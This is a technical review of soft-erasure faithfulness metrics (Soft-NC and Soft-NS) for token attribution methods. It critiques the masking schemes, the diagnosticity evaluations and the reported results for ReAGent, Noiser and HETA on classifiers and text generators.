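The later literature contains two versions of the masking formula. Zhao and Aletras define the mask as a list of 0s and 1s and describe removing elements of the embedding. Zhao and Shan repeat this definition, and Ghasemi Madani and colleagues add that the list is as long as the embedding. Huang and Chan instead use a single 0 or 1 for each token, which multiplies the entire embedding. Read literally, their formula either keeps or blanks the whole token, and the attribution score only sets the probability of each outcome. They also count the expected number of words kept, which fits this reading.

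Masking individual elements and masking whole tokens keep the same amount on average, but the amount varies much more between runs when whole tokens are masked. For a token with a score of 0.5 and a 768-element embedding, masking individual elements keeps a fraction with a standard deviation of about 0.018, so the model nearly always receives between 46% and 54% of the embedding. With whole-token masking, the model receives either all of the embedding or none of it, and the standard deviation is 0.5.

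For method A in the four-word example, whole-token masking can produce only four results. These are the ones for Soft-NS:

| Words that the mask keeps | Chance of this mask | Probability of "positive" | Soft-NS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "like" and "movie" | 0.16 | 0.95 | 1 |
| only "like" | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.778 |
| only "movie" | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.222 |
| neither | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0 |

The average is again 0.667, but no single run produces that value, and the standard deviation is 0.32 instead of 0.012. Averaging over 15 masks reduces the standard deviation to about 0.08, and matching that of one element-wise mask would take 768 whole-token masks. With 15 masks each, A would still rank behind A′ about one time in five on this sentence. Averaging over many texts reduces the problem, so it is more serious when judging the explanation of one prediction than when comparing methods over a dataset.

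Whole-token masking is random hard erasure. Each run blanks some tokens and leaves the others intact, so the masking is graded only when averaged over many runs. It improves on the usual deletion test because it uses the sizes of the scores and needs no fixed rationale length, but in every run the model still receives a text with many tokens missing.

Zhao and Aletras claim that their metrics are more robust to this problem because they avoid masking whole tokens. The claim has some merit, at least for BERT. Its training applies dropout to about a tenth of the embedding elements, so a lightly masked embedding is not entirely new to the model. But soft erasure often removes far more than a tenth. A token with a score of 0.1 loses 90% of its elements under Soft-NS, and a token with a score of 0 disappears completely, like "I" and "this" in the example. If the conversion rule sets the lowest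 score to 0 and the highest to 1, Soft-NS completely erases the lowest-scoring token in every text, and Soft-NC completely erases the highest-scoring one. Huang and Chan acknowledge a similar limitation in their own versions, whose masked embeddings may still differ from those of natural text.

Element-wise masking has its own weakness, because it produces graded scores only if the model responds gradually. Suppose the imaginary classifier fully detected a word when at least half of its embedding remained, and otherwise didn't detect it at all. For Soft-NS, method A keeps about 80% of "like" and 20% of "movie", while method A′ keeps 60% and 40%. The classifier detects only "like" in both cases, so both methods get a Soft-NS of 0.778. Their Soft-NC is also 0.778. These are the hard scores for a one-token rationale, and they again fail to distinguish A from A′. Whole-token masking would still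 give the two methods different averages, 0.667 and 0.556, because it never gives the classifier part of a word.

A real network probably lies between these two imaginary classifiers. Models differ in how gradually they respond to missing elements, and the soft scores measure that response together with the quality of the attribution. The two kinds of mask can therefore give different averages on a real model, so results from one may not hold for the other.

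### Noise and fractional attention masks

Zhao and Aletras tried two other ways of erasing tokens by degrees before they settled on random zeros.

One option was to add Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to the embeddings, in one of two ways. The first variant multiplies each element of a token's embedding by the token's attribution score and by a random number, then adds the result to the original element. If "like" has a score of 0.8 and the random number for one element is 0.5, that element grows by 40%, while a random number of −0.5 would shrink it by 40%. The second variant multiplies the embedding by the random numbers alone and uses the score to set their spread. Both variants add more noise to more important tokens. This suits comprehensiveness, which is supposed to damage the important tokens, but sufficiency would need more noise on the unimportant ones.

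This kind of noise needs a strength setting. Zhao and Aletras tried seven between 0.005 and 2, separately for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Random zeros don't need one, because the scores fully determine the masking once they lie between 0 and 1. Noise centred on zero also doesn't weaken a token on average. In the four-word example, it would leave the average strength of "like" unchanged, and a classifier that simply adds up its evidence would on average give the same probability as before.

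The other alternative changed the attention mask instead of the embeddings. The mask has one entry per token, normally 1 if the transformer may draw information from that token and 0 if it may not. Zhao and Aletras replaced these entries with fractions based on the attribution scores, so that the model would draw less on some tokens than on others.

They report, without giving figures, that random zeros did better than either alternative in early experiments, and they ran the full experiments only with random zeros. They suggest that the alternatives may be sensitive to tuning, such as the choice of standard deviation for the noise. That is plausible for the noise, but it explains less about the attention mask, which has no standard deviation to tune.

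The way BERT is commonly implemented may have hurt the attention mask. Common implementations convert each mask entry into a penalty on attention to that token, with no penalty for an entry of 1 and an enormous one for an entry of 0. An entry of 0.9 gets a tenth of that enormous penalty, which is still enough to hide the token completely if any other token has a clearly higher entry. If the fractions went through this conversion, the model would have attended almost only to the top-scored token, and the soft mask would have worked much like a hard one.

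## Do soft scores tell real attributions from random ones?

Zhao and Aletras judged their soft metrics by diagnosticity, the share of cases in which a metric rates a real attribution above a random one. On average, Soft-NC and Soft-NS had higher diagnosticity than NC and NS, but the improvement was less consistent than Zhao and Aletras claim. Only Soft-NC rated the real attribution higher more than half of the time.

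### What diagnosticity assumes

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, introduced diagnosticity because existing metrics contradicted each other and nobody had a way to choose between them. Suppose u and v are two attributions for the same prediction, and u is the more faithful one. The diagnosticity of a metric F is the probability that F agrees:

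diagnosticity of F = P(F rates u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

To estimate it, one collects many such pairs and counts:

diagnosticity of F ≈ (pairs in which F rates u above v) / (all pairs)

This test requires pairs of attributions in which one is known to be more faithful, but nobody knows the true reasons for a network's predictions. Chan and colleagues therefore take one attribution, u, from a real method and create the other, v, by giving each token a random score between 0 and 1. Only u uses information about the model, so it is very likely to be more faithful.

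It won't be in every pair, since random scores can happen to favour the right word. Chan and colleagues write ε for the chance that the assumption fails, and prove that the measured diagnosticity differs from the true one by no more than ε. Suppose a metric identifies the better attribution 80% of the time, whichever one that is, and the random attribution is better in 10% of pairs. The metric then prefers the real attribution in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of pairs. More generally, if the metric identifies the better attribution with probability a,

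measured diagnosticity = 0.5 + (1 − 2ε)(a − 0.5)

So bad pairs pull every metric towards 0.5. If ε is below one half and the metrics' errors are symmetric in this way, the differences between metrics shrink but their order stays the same. A comparison between NC and Soft-NC on the same pairs can therefore be sound even if some of the real attributions are poor.

Chan and colleagues presume that ε is small but don't measure it. Checking this is hard because the usual evidence that an attribution method beats random scores comes from faithfulness metrics. Basu and Chakraborty compute a win rate that is almost the same quantity as diagnosticity, but they take a low value as evidence against the attribution, whereas Chan and colleagues take it as evidence against the metric. The number alone doesn't show which is at fault, since even a perfect metric would have a diagnosticity of only 1 − ε.

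### The scores that soft erasure had to beat

Chan and colleagues tested six metrics on film-review sentences (SST), longer film reviews (IMDb) and news articles (AG News). They used BERT and a CNN, an older and simpler type of network. For each dataset and model combination, they drew 8,000 pairs, choosing the text and the attribution method at random each time. The methods were LIME, word omission (which deletes one word at a time and records the drop in probability), and two versions each of plain gradients and integrated gradients.

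| Metric | What it measures | BERT | CNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensiveness | Drop in probability without the rationale | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | Drop in probability with only the rationale | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity | Whether the probability rises in step with the scores as tokens return, least important first | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation | Whether removing higher-scored tokens leaves a lower probability | 66.9% | 71.0% |
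| Decision flip, fraction of tokens | Share of tokens to delete before the predicted class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Decision flip, top token | Whether deleting the top token changes the class | 8.1% | 10.5% |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency came first and second for both models. They also took less compute, needing at most five runs of the model per attribution, while monotonicity and correlation needed one run per token, or 87 on average. Chan and colleagues recommended comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so Zhao and Aletras were trying to improve on the two best metrics in this comparison.

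### The 2023 experiment

Zhao and Aletras fine-tuned BERT on the SST and AG News datasets, SciBERT (a version of BERT trained on scientific papers) on Evidence Inference, and RoBERTa on MultiRC. They trained each model with five random seeds and averaged the results. In Evidence Inference, the model takes the abstract of a medical trial and classifies how a treatment compares with an alternative on some outcome. In MultiRC, it takes a passage, a question and a candidate answer, and classifies the answer as true or false.

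The five attribution methods were attention, input×gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and scaled attention, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. Chan and colleagues had sampled their pairs, but Zhao and Aletras used every combination of text and method. They averaged NC and NS over the usual five rationale lengths.

The table below gives their diagnosticity scores for each dataset. The "soft higher" columns count the attribution methods, out of five, for which the soft metric had the higher diagnosticity in the paper's appendix.

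| Dataset | NC | Soft-NC | Soft higher | NS | Soft-NS | Soft higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST | 0.409 | 0.431 | 3 | 0.384 | 0.467 | 4 |
| AG News | 0.416 | 0.649 | 5 | 0.385 | 0.294 | 1 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.315 | 0.628 | 5 | 0.344 | 0.560 | 5 |
| MultiRC | 0.434 | 0.406 | 0 | 0.282 | 0.527 | 5 |
| Average | 0.394 | 0.529 | 13 of 20 | 0.349 | 0.462 | 15 of 20 |

The average gain is substantial, at 0.135 for comprehensiveness and 0.113 for sufficiency. But the whole gain for Soft-NC comes from AG News and Evidence Inference, because its gain of 0.022 on SST is roughly canceled by a loss on MultiRC. The SST gain also depends on DeepLIFT, without which Soft-NC would average 0.398 on that dataset and NC 0.408.

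### Sixteen wins out of eighteen

Zhao and Aletras report that their soft metrics beat the hard ones in 16 of 18 cases. Ten of these cases come from a table of averages for each attribution method, and eight from a table of averages for each dataset. Both tables summarise the same 40 comparisons in the appendix, so the 18 cases count the same evidence twice.

The soft metrics did better in all ten comparisons by method and in six of the eight by dataset. Averaging by method hides the failures because it combines datasets where soft erasure helped with those where it didn't. For example, Soft-NS did worse than NS on AG News for four of the five methods, but large gains on Evidence Inference and MultiRC outweighed this in every method's average.

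In the table, the two losses are Soft-NS on AG News and Soft-NC on MultiRC. In the text, Zhao and Aletras instead name Soft-NC on AG News and Soft-NS on MultiRC. This looks like a mistake, since the appendix agrees with the table.

The soft metric has higher diagnosticity than the hard one in 28 of the appendix's 40 comparisons (70%) and lower in 11, with one tie. That is a clear majority, but well short of 16 out of 18 (89%). It also doesn't fit Zhao and Aletras's claim in the abstract that the soft metrics "consistently prefer more faithful explanations" compared to the hard ones.

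The 40 comparisons are also not independent, because the five methods tend to win or lose together within a dataset. It is fairer to count the eight comparisons by dataset, and six wins out of eight could easily be luck (two-sided sign test, p = 0.29).

Zhao and Aletras report statistical significance using a rank-sum test with a threshold of p < 0.01. In the table by dataset, they mark five of the eight differences as significant, including Soft-NC on MultiRC, where the soft metric was worse. The marks appear exactly where all five soft values lie on the same side of all five hard values. This is the pattern a rank-sum test on two groups of five produces, since its p-value falls below 0.01 only when the groups don't overlap.

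The test therefore seems to have treated the five attribution methods as independent observations, although the paper doesn't explicitly say so. The methods explain the same models on the same texts, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence. They also can't show whether the result would hold on a fifth dataset. Without Evidence Inference, Soft-NC's average falls from 0.529 to 0.495.

### Why are so many values below one half?

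A metric that chose between the two attributions at random would have a diagnosticity of 0.5. Of the four metrics, only Soft-NC exceeds this on average. In the appendix, 11 of the 20 values for Soft-NC are above 0.5, compared with nine for Soft-NS, three for NC and none for NS. Zhao and Aletras don't discuss this threshold.

Chance can't explain diagnosticity values as low as 0.28 or 0.35. The smallest test set has 720 texts, enough that a metric that guessed at random would usually score between 0.46 and 0.54. Unnatural inputs aren't a sufficient explanation either, because if they only added noise to the scores, they would push diagnosticity towards 0.5, not below it. Something must be systematically favouring random attributions over real ones.

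Ties are one possible explanation. The formula counts a pair as a success only if the real attribution scores strictly higher, so a tie counts as a failure. The top-token metric in the table from Chan and colleagues is an extreme case. Deleting one token rarely changes the predicted class, so the metric usually gives both attributions a 0. Its diagnosticity is 8%, but many of the other 92% of pairs are ties.

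*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) found the same pattern with metrics for a language model's written explanations. One metric replaces the model's written reasoning with dots and checks whether the answer changes. On a fact-checking task, this yes-or-no version had a diagnosticity of 0.008, while a version that measured the change in the answer's score had 0.824. The yes-or-no version presumably gave the same result for both explanations almost every time.

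NC and NS are graded metrics, but they can still produce ties because their formulas set negative drops to zero. Suppose the model gives its prediction a probability of 0.97 on the full text. Deleting the real rationale raises it to 0.98, and deleting the random one raises it to 0.99. Raw comprehensiveness is −0.01 for the real rationale and −0.02 for the random one, so the real one scores higher. NC is 0 for both, and the tie counts as a failure.

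How much this matters is uncertain. NC averages over five rationale lengths, so two attributions normally tie exactly only if both have negative drops at all five. Soft-NC does not average over lengths, so clipping should produce ties more easily, yet it has higher diagnosticity than NC.

Texts with a zero denominator could be more damaging. All four metrics divide by D, which is 0 if the model gives the predicted class at least as high a probability on the all-zero input as on the full text. Common numerical libraries then return infinity or "not a number", and the comparison between the two attributions is false. Zhao and Aletras don't say how they handled such texts. If they didn't treat them separately, each of these texts counted as a failure for every metric.

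One can work out how many ties it would take to explain a given value. If a metric prefers the real attribution in a share w of pairs, and ties account for at least 1 − 2w, then it doesn't prefer random attributions overall. This gives the following break-even points:

| Metric | Diagnosticity | Ties needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soft-NS, average | 0.462 | 8% |
| NC, average | 0.394 | 21% |
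| NS, average | 0.349 | 30% |
| Soft-NS on AG News | 0.294 | 41% |
| NS on MultiRC | 0.282 | 44% |

Ties could plausibly explain the first row, but the last two are harder to explain this way. On AG News, Soft-NC ranked the real attribution above the random one in up to 65.8% of cases, depending on the method. Undefined scores affect all the metrics equally, so they can account for ties in at most 34.2% of cases on that dataset. Soft-NS would need ties in 41% of cases to have ranked real and random attributions higher equally often. Either clipping produced the remaining ties, or Soft-NS ranked random attributions above real ones more often than the reverse on AG News.

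A soft comparison with random attribution scores can depend on the sizes of the scores. In an experiment by Huang and Chan, random scores got a higher Soft-NS than six of seven real methods, apparently because the random scores kept far more of the text.

Reporting wins, ties and losses separately would resolve much of this. Counting each tie as half a success would too, because 0.5 would then be the right benchmark for chance.

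### Two experiments that disagree

The hard metrics had far higher diagnosticity in Chan and colleagues' earlier experiment than in Zhao and Aletras's, even though both teams used BERT on SST and AG News with the same five rationale lengths. On SST, comprehensiveness scored 75.4% in the earlier experiment and NC scored 40.9% in the later one. On AG News, the figures were 74.2% and 41.6%. For sufficiency, they were 71.0% and 38.4% on SST, and 70.4% and 38.5% on AG News.

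Normalisation alone doesn't explain this. Both attributions in a pair explain the same prediction, so NC divides both drops by the same D, which can't change which attribution wins as long as D is positive. Clipping and undefined scores can change the winner, but the raw scores that Chan and colleagues used are never clipped or undefined.

The choice of attribution methods must also matter. About a third of the earlier pairs used LIME or word omission, which work by removing words and so resemble the test. But even if those two methods had beaten random scores on comprehensiveness every time, the gradient-based methods in the remaining pairs would have had to beat them about 63% of the time on SST and 61% on AG News to produce the reported totals. In Zhao and Aletras's results, the three methods that rely on gradients or activation differences (input×gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT)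 averaged only 45% and 35% with NC.

The methods differ slightly, and Zaman and Belinkov's results show how much depends on how each token's gradients are reduced to a single number. Still, a gap this large suggests that something in the scoring also lowered the 2023 values. If so, the experiment shows that Soft-NC and Soft-NS beat NC and NS as Zhao and Aletras computed them, but not that they beat the raw metrics Chan and colleagues recommended. On the two datasets both teams used, no soft score reaches the raw metrics' 70–75%, though the attribution methods differ.

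### Beating random scores doesn't put real methods in order

People mostly use faithfulness metrics to choose between real attribution methods, but a metric can have high diagnosticity without helping with that choice. For example, in the previous section's sentence, "I like this movie", the classifier relies mainly on "like" and somewhat on "movie". Methods A and A′ rank these two words correctly, while method B reverses them.

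With a two-token rationale, all three methods select "like" and "movie" and get a perfect NC of 1. A random rationale gets the same score only if it contains the same two words, which happens one time in six. Each real method therefore scores higher than random 83% of the time, but B scores the same as A.

With a one-token rationale, A and A′ each beat a random choice 75% of the time and B does so 50% of the time, an average of 67%. Diagnosticity is lower at this length, but the test correctly ranks B last. Choosing the rationale length by diagnosticity would therefore favor the other length, at which the test can't detect B's mistake.

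Real metrics can also disagree about which method is best, even when both distinguish real attributions from random ones to some extent. On SST, sufficiency scored real attributions better than random ones in 72% of pairs, and the decision-flip metric that counts deleted tokens did so in 64%. Chan and colleagues compare the two metrics on a CNN reading "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Sufficiency ranks word omission first and LIME last among four methods, while the decision-flip metric ranks LIME first and word omission last, so at least one of the rankings must be wrong for this sentence.

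*Back to the Baseline* (2025) makes a related argument about deletion tests, which remove features, and insertion tests, which add them back. It argues that the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on what replaces the removed features. Soft erasure also involves such a choice, since it replaces the masked elements with zeros.

Using diagnosticity itself to rank attribution methods is also risky. Zhao and Aletras call DeepLIFT the most faithful method according to Soft-NC because it beat random scores most often (56.1% of the time, on average). But this figure doesn't show by how much it beat them, and DeepLIFT's lead comes entirely from SST. On the other three datasets together, it ranks third of five, and all five methods are within two percentage points of each other.

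A stricter test would compare two plausible explanations, one of which is known to be right. Zaman and Srivastava do this for written explanations by editing the facts stored in a model. For example, they might edit one copy of a model to give Berlin as the capital of France, and another to give London. Both copies answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons, so each copy's explanation is unfaithful to the other copy. The most reliable metric they tested rewords the model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. It scored above 0.5 in all eight combinations of task and model, but the difference was statistically significant in only five. Their results don't cover token attributions, and the test only works if the edits succeed, which was doubtful for one of their four tasks.

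For token attributions, Chan and colleagues suggest using a transparent model, such as a linear regression, whose weights show the correct explanation. The four-word classifier is such a model. Soft erasure gives a higher score to an attribution that gives "movie" zero importance than to one that matches the classifier's weights exactly. A comparison with random scores wouldn't reveal this error, because both attributions beat random scores most of the time.

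## How are soft scores computed for text generators?

For classifiers, Soft-NC and Soft-NS measure how far the probability of one class falls, but a text generator has no fixed classes. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands, adds one token to the text, and repeats. In 2024, Zhao and Shan adapted the two metrics for text generators, keeping Zhao and Aletras's original masking but changing how to measure its effect on the output.

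Later papers sometimes confuse the two contributions. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues credit the generator version to Zhao and Aletras, while Huang and Chan credit the metrics as a whole to Zhao and Shan.

### Why one token's probability is not enough

The obvious way to adapt the scores is to treat the generated token as the label. Zhao and Shan tried this and found that the probability of a single token was too sensitive. Masking often reduced it to almost nothing. If that happens with both good and bad attributions, the metric can't distinguish them. Rescaling might have helped, but they thought it impractical because each input might need a different scale.

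Suppose a prompt mentions a flight to Japan and ends with "I was staying in the capital,". A model with only three tokens in its vocabulary gives "Tokyo" a probability of 0.60, "Kyoto" 0.30 and "London" 0.10. One mask changes these to 0.01, 0.89 and 0.10, and another changes them to 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. The probability of "Tokyo" falls by 0.59 both times, even though the most likely token is still a Japanese city after the first mask but not after the second.

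### Comparing whole distributions

Zhao and Shan instead compare the probabilities of all tokens before and after masking, using the Hellinger distance. For two distributions P and Q over the same vocabulary, it is

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) · √( Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

where the sum runs over every token i. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. In the Tokyo example, it is 0.55 for the first mask and 0.68 for the second, so it registers the difference that the probability of "Tokyo" missed.

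As before, K is the masked input that mostly keeps the important tokens, and L is the one that mostly removes them. Write d(K) and d(L) for the Hellinger distances between the model's output on the full text and its output on each masked text, and d(0) for the distance to the zero baseline. Then:

Soft-NC = d(L) / d(0)

Soft-NS = max(0, d(0) − d(K)) / d(0)

In an example with a two-word vocabulary, the original output is (0.9, 0.1) and the zero baseline is (0.1, 0.9), so d(0) is 0.632. If masking changes the output to (0.5, 0.5), its distance from the original is 0.325. Soft-NC is then 0.325 / 0.632 = 0.514 if the mask removed the important content, or Soft-NS is 0.486 if the mask kept it. The table adds other possible outputs.

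| Output on the masked text | Distance from the original | Soft-NC, if the mask removed important content | Soft-NS, if the mask kept it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.156 | 0.247 | 0.753 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.325 | 0.514 | 0.486 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.632 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.05, 0.95) | 0.693 | 1.095 | 0 |

In the first row, masking made the model *more* confident in its original choice. The classifier formulas would treat this as no change, giving a Soft-NC of 0 and a Soft-NS of 1. The Hellinger distance doesn't distinguish increases from decreases, so the same change now raises the comprehensiveness score and lowers the sufficiency score. The distance also includes changes in the probabilities of tokens the model didn't choose. If "Kyoto" and "London" swapped probabilities while "Tokyo" stayed at 0.60, the distance would be 0.23, even though the attribution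 was supposed to explain "Tokyo".

In the last row, Soft-NC exceeds 1 because the masked text moves the model further from its original prediction than an all-zero input does. Soft-NS has a minimum of 0, which it takes in such cases. Like Soft-NC, NC can exceed 1.

Soft-NC can get much larger when d(0) is small, as NC can when D is small. With a baseline of (0.8, 0.2), d(0) would be only 0.100, and the (0.5, 0.5) output would get a Soft-NC of 3.24. Huang and Chan tested two models on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions. For one model, after they equalised how much text each method kept, every method's average Soft-NC was between 1.56 and 2.40. Random scores averaged 1.89, so a Soft-NC of 1.9 can be no better than chance. For the other model, the averages were between 0.40 and 0.50.

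### Scoring a whole passage

An attribution for a generator explains one token at a time, because the model makes a new prediction at every step. A 20-token answer has 20 sets of scores, each covering the prompt and the tokens generated so far. To save computation, Zhao and Shan evaluate every fifth generated token and average the results, so this answer would need four evaluations. When a task has a single target word, they evaluate only that word.

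Evaluating every fifth token gives an arbitrary sample. Some of these tokens will be names or facts, and others will be words like "of" that grammar nearly determines. The interval is a setting in the original code. In later work, Huang and Chan keep it, but Ghasemi Madani and colleagues generate ten tokens and evaluate them all.

### Reporting scores relative to random

Zhao and Shan don't report the soft scores themselves. They divide each score by the score of a random attribution and take the logarithm:

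reported value = log(score of the method / score of random attributions)

A value of 0 means the attribution is no better than random, and a negative value means it is worse. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, 0.69 means twice the random score and 3.9 means about 50 times.

This puts the random baseline directly into the result, but it hides the size of the scores. A method that gets 0.90 where random scores get 0.45 has a log ratio of 0.69. A method that gets 0.05 where random scores get 0.001 has a log ratio of 3.9, although it hardly affected the model's output. Huang and Chan's results on long film reviews, which they report without logarithms, show that such small scores do occur. Random attributions had a Soft-NC of 0.005, and the best method, their own Grad-ELLM, had 0.013. That is a log ratio of about 0.96. For Soft-NS, the same two attributions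 had 0.132 and 0.138, a log ratio of only 0.04. (Raw scores also depend on how much of the text each method keeps, which the next section examines.)

The result also depends on whether one takes the logarithm before or after averaging across texts. Suppose a method scores 0.4 on each of two texts, while random attributions score 0.4 on the first and 0.0004 on the second. Averaging the scores first gives a log ratio of 0.69. Computing the log ratio for each text and then averaging gives 3.45, because the random score on the second text is close to zero. Zhao and Shan don't specify which order they used.

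### ReAGent

Zhao and Shan used these metrics to test ReAGent, their own attribution method. ReAGent starts with random importance scores, replaces about 30% of the tokens with ones predicted by RoBERTa, and measures the change in the target token's probability. If the probability falls, ReAGent raises the scores of the replaced tokens and lowers the others. It repeats this process until the target token stays among the model's top few predictions when most of the unimportant tokens are replaced.

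They compared ReAGent with seven older methods on three GPT models and three OPT models, which had between 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters. These are old and small models by current standards. There were three tasks:

- **LongRA** has prompts like the one about Japan, with an irrelevant sentence inserted between the clue and the target word.
- **TellMeWhy** asks why a character in a short story did something.
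- **WikiBio** asks the model to continue a biography.

The table gives average log ratios over the six models.

| Task | Soft-NC, ReAGent | Soft-NC, best older method | Soft-NS, ReAGent | Soft-NS, best older method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongRA | 5.40 | 1.87 (integrated gradients) | 1.14 | 0.45 (integrated gradients) |
| TellMeWhy | 3.49 | 2.16 (attention) | 0.85 | 0.05 (integrated gradients) |
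| WikiBio | 1.98 | 1.91 (LIME) | 1.09 | 0.77 (integrated gradients) |

The table's figures for ReAGent on TellMeWhy are the averages of the six individual results in the paper's appendix. The averages in the paper's summary are higher, at 4.50 and 1.02.

ReAGent beat random attributions in all 36 combinations of model, task and metric, which no other method did. It had the highest score in 14 of 18 cases for Soft-NC but only 9 of 18 for Soft-NS. On GPT-J, the largest GPT model tested, it came first in one of six cases.

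The sizes of the log ratios are harder to interpret. ReAGent's highest value was 7.56, for Soft-NC with GPT-2 on LongRA. If the logarithms are natural, that is about 1,900 times the random score. Random attributions must then have had a Soft-NC of around 0.0005 or less, unless masking often moved the output well past the zero baseline. With a random score that small, a tiny absolute change in it would greatly change the result.

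A large log ratio can be weak evidence that an attribution differs from random. With the largest OPT model on TellMeWhy, LIME had a Soft-NC log ratio of −4.58, or about 1% of the random score, but the difference from random was not significant. Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, had a log ratio of only 0.002 in the same setting, yet its difference from random was significant. The significance test, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, depends on how consistently one attribution outscores the other across texts, whereas a few texts with extreme scores can dominate a ratio. More than half of the older methods' results did not differ significantly from random.

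ReAGent's scores varied with its settings too. On LongRA with the smallest GPT-2, its Soft-NC log ratio ranged from 1.48 to 4.01, a roughly twelvefold difference in the underlying score. Zhao and Shan also tried replacing tokens with random words instead of RoBERTa's guesses. This raised Soft-NC on all six models but didn't consistently improve Soft-NS, and it often took thousands of steps, compared with a few hundred for RoBERTa's guesses.

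### Noiser and the sum of two scores

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues tested Noiser on newer models, two each from the Qwen2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Noiser scores tokens by adding noise to their embeddings, using the largest amount that leaves the prediction unchanged no matter which single token receives it. The tasks were LongRA, WikiBio and Known, a set of short factual prompts such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of". For Known and LongRA, they used only prompts that the model completed correctly.

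They add the log ratios for Soft-NC and Soft-NS and call the sum the faithfulness score. Noiser had the highest sum for every model on every task, with averages of 1.81, 5.07 and 5.58. Their appendix gives the two parts separately, which average as follows:

| Task | Noiser, Soft-NS | Noiser, Soft-NC | Noiser, sum | Best other method, sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | 0.31 | 1.50 | 1.81 | 0.59 (input×gradient) |
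| LongRA | 0.60 | 4.47 | 5.07 | 3.01 (occlusion) |
| WikiBio | 1.64 | 3.94 | 5.58 | 3.67 (occlusion) |

Noiser ranked first in all 18 cases on Soft-NC, which contributes most of each sum, but in only nine on Soft-NS. Its average lead over occlusion, which hides parts of the input and measures how the model's confidence changes, was just 0.04 on Known, 0.08 on LongRA and 0.43 on WikiBio.

The sum can also rank a method first even though it fails one of the two tests. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 on LongRA, Noiser's Soft-NS log ratio was −0.96, the worst of the ten methods. If the logarithm is natural, Noiser scored less than 40% of the random score, so the tokens it marked as important were a poor basis for reproducing the prediction. But its Soft-NC log ratio was 4.14, which made its sum 3.18, the highest of the ten. Adding the two metrics treats them as interchangeable, which defeats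 the purpose of having both. It also gives more weight to whichever metric has the smaller random baseline, because its log ratios tend to be larger.

Some of the comparison figures on LongRA look wrong. For eight of the nine other methods, the two Gemma models have identical scores to four decimal places, which is very unlikely for networks of such different sizes. One column is probably a copy of the other, which would affect the other methods' averages but not Noiser's.

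Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also gave the top-ranked half of the words to a larger language model and asked it to complete the prompt. It succeeded for 51% of prompts with the words occlusion ranked highest and 45% with Noiser's. They treat this as a test of plausibility, so the result doesn't contradict the soft scores, though a different method scores best.

### HETA

In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) also use Soft-NC and Soft-NS, and credit both earlier papers correctly. HETA combines three measurements for each token: how much of its content reaches the predicted token through attention, how sharply the gradient changes around its embedding (measured with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives), and how far the output distribution shifts when the token is masked. They tested it on GPT-J, Phi-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, which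 range from 3 to 70 billion parameters, using the same three tasks as Zhao and Shan. The table shows the range of HETA's scores across the four models and the highest score any of the nine other methods got on any model.

| Task | Soft-NC, HETA | Soft-NC, highest other | Soft-NS, HETA | Soft-NS, highest other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongRA | 9.9 to 10.8 | 2.15 | 2.31 to 2.60 | 0.61 |
| TellMeWhy | 8.6 to 9.5 | 1.89 | 2.04 to 2.25 | 0.56 |
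| WikiBio | 3.7 to 4.2 | 1.91 | 2.10 to 2.30 | 1.20 |

There are several reasons to doubt these results, which would be by far the best of the three papers. The results tables don't give the scale. Some other methods have negative scores, which the Hellinger formulas can't produce, so the values are presumably logarithms of each method's score divided by the random score. If the logarithms are natural, HETA's Soft-NC of 10.3 for GPT-J on LongRA would mean that its raw score was about 30,000 times the random score. Even if random attributions had a raw Soft-NC of only 0.0005, HETA's would have to be about 15.

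The comparison figures for GPT-J are a bigger problem. Five of the nine rows match, to within rounding, the averages over six models that Zhao and Shan published in 2024, and four of those rows carry a different method's name. For example, the scores for attention rollout are Zhao and Shan's averages for LIME, and those for ContextCite, which they didn't test, are their averages for input×gradient. Thirty matching numbers can't be a coincidence, so whatever the cause, these rows are not measurements of the named methods on GPT-J. ReAGent's Soft-NC on LongRA with GPT-J is also only 1.68, compared with 5.48 in Zhao and Shan's paper, a roughly 45-fold difference in the underlying ratio.

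Pramanik and colleagues support their ranking with a second test, on passages that combine an irrelevant story with the evidence for an answer. The score is the share of attribution on the evidence minus the share on the story. Since the shares add up to 1, the score can't exceed 1, but HETA's reported scores are between 4.25 and 5.10. HETA may still be a good method, but its lead needs an independent replication that reports raw scores.

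## Can larger attribution scores alone raise a soft score?

Yes, an attribution that gives every token a score of 1 gets a perfect Soft-NS and Soft-NC, even though it doesn't distinguish between tokens. Real attribution methods produce scores of very different sizes, so a method can do well in a soft comparison just because its scores are large.

Hard tests avoid a similar problem by fixing the rationale's length. Soft erasure removes that constraint, and nothing else in its formulas limits how much of the text an attribution can mark as important.

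### A score of 1 for every token

If every score is 1, the Soft-NS mask keeps every element of every embedding. The masked input K is then the full text X, and

Soft-NS = 1 − max(0, p(X) − p(X)) / D = 1

The Soft-NC mask keeps each element with probability 1 − 1 = 0. The masked input L is then the all-zero input, and

Soft-NC = max(0, p(X) − p(0)) / D = D / D = 1

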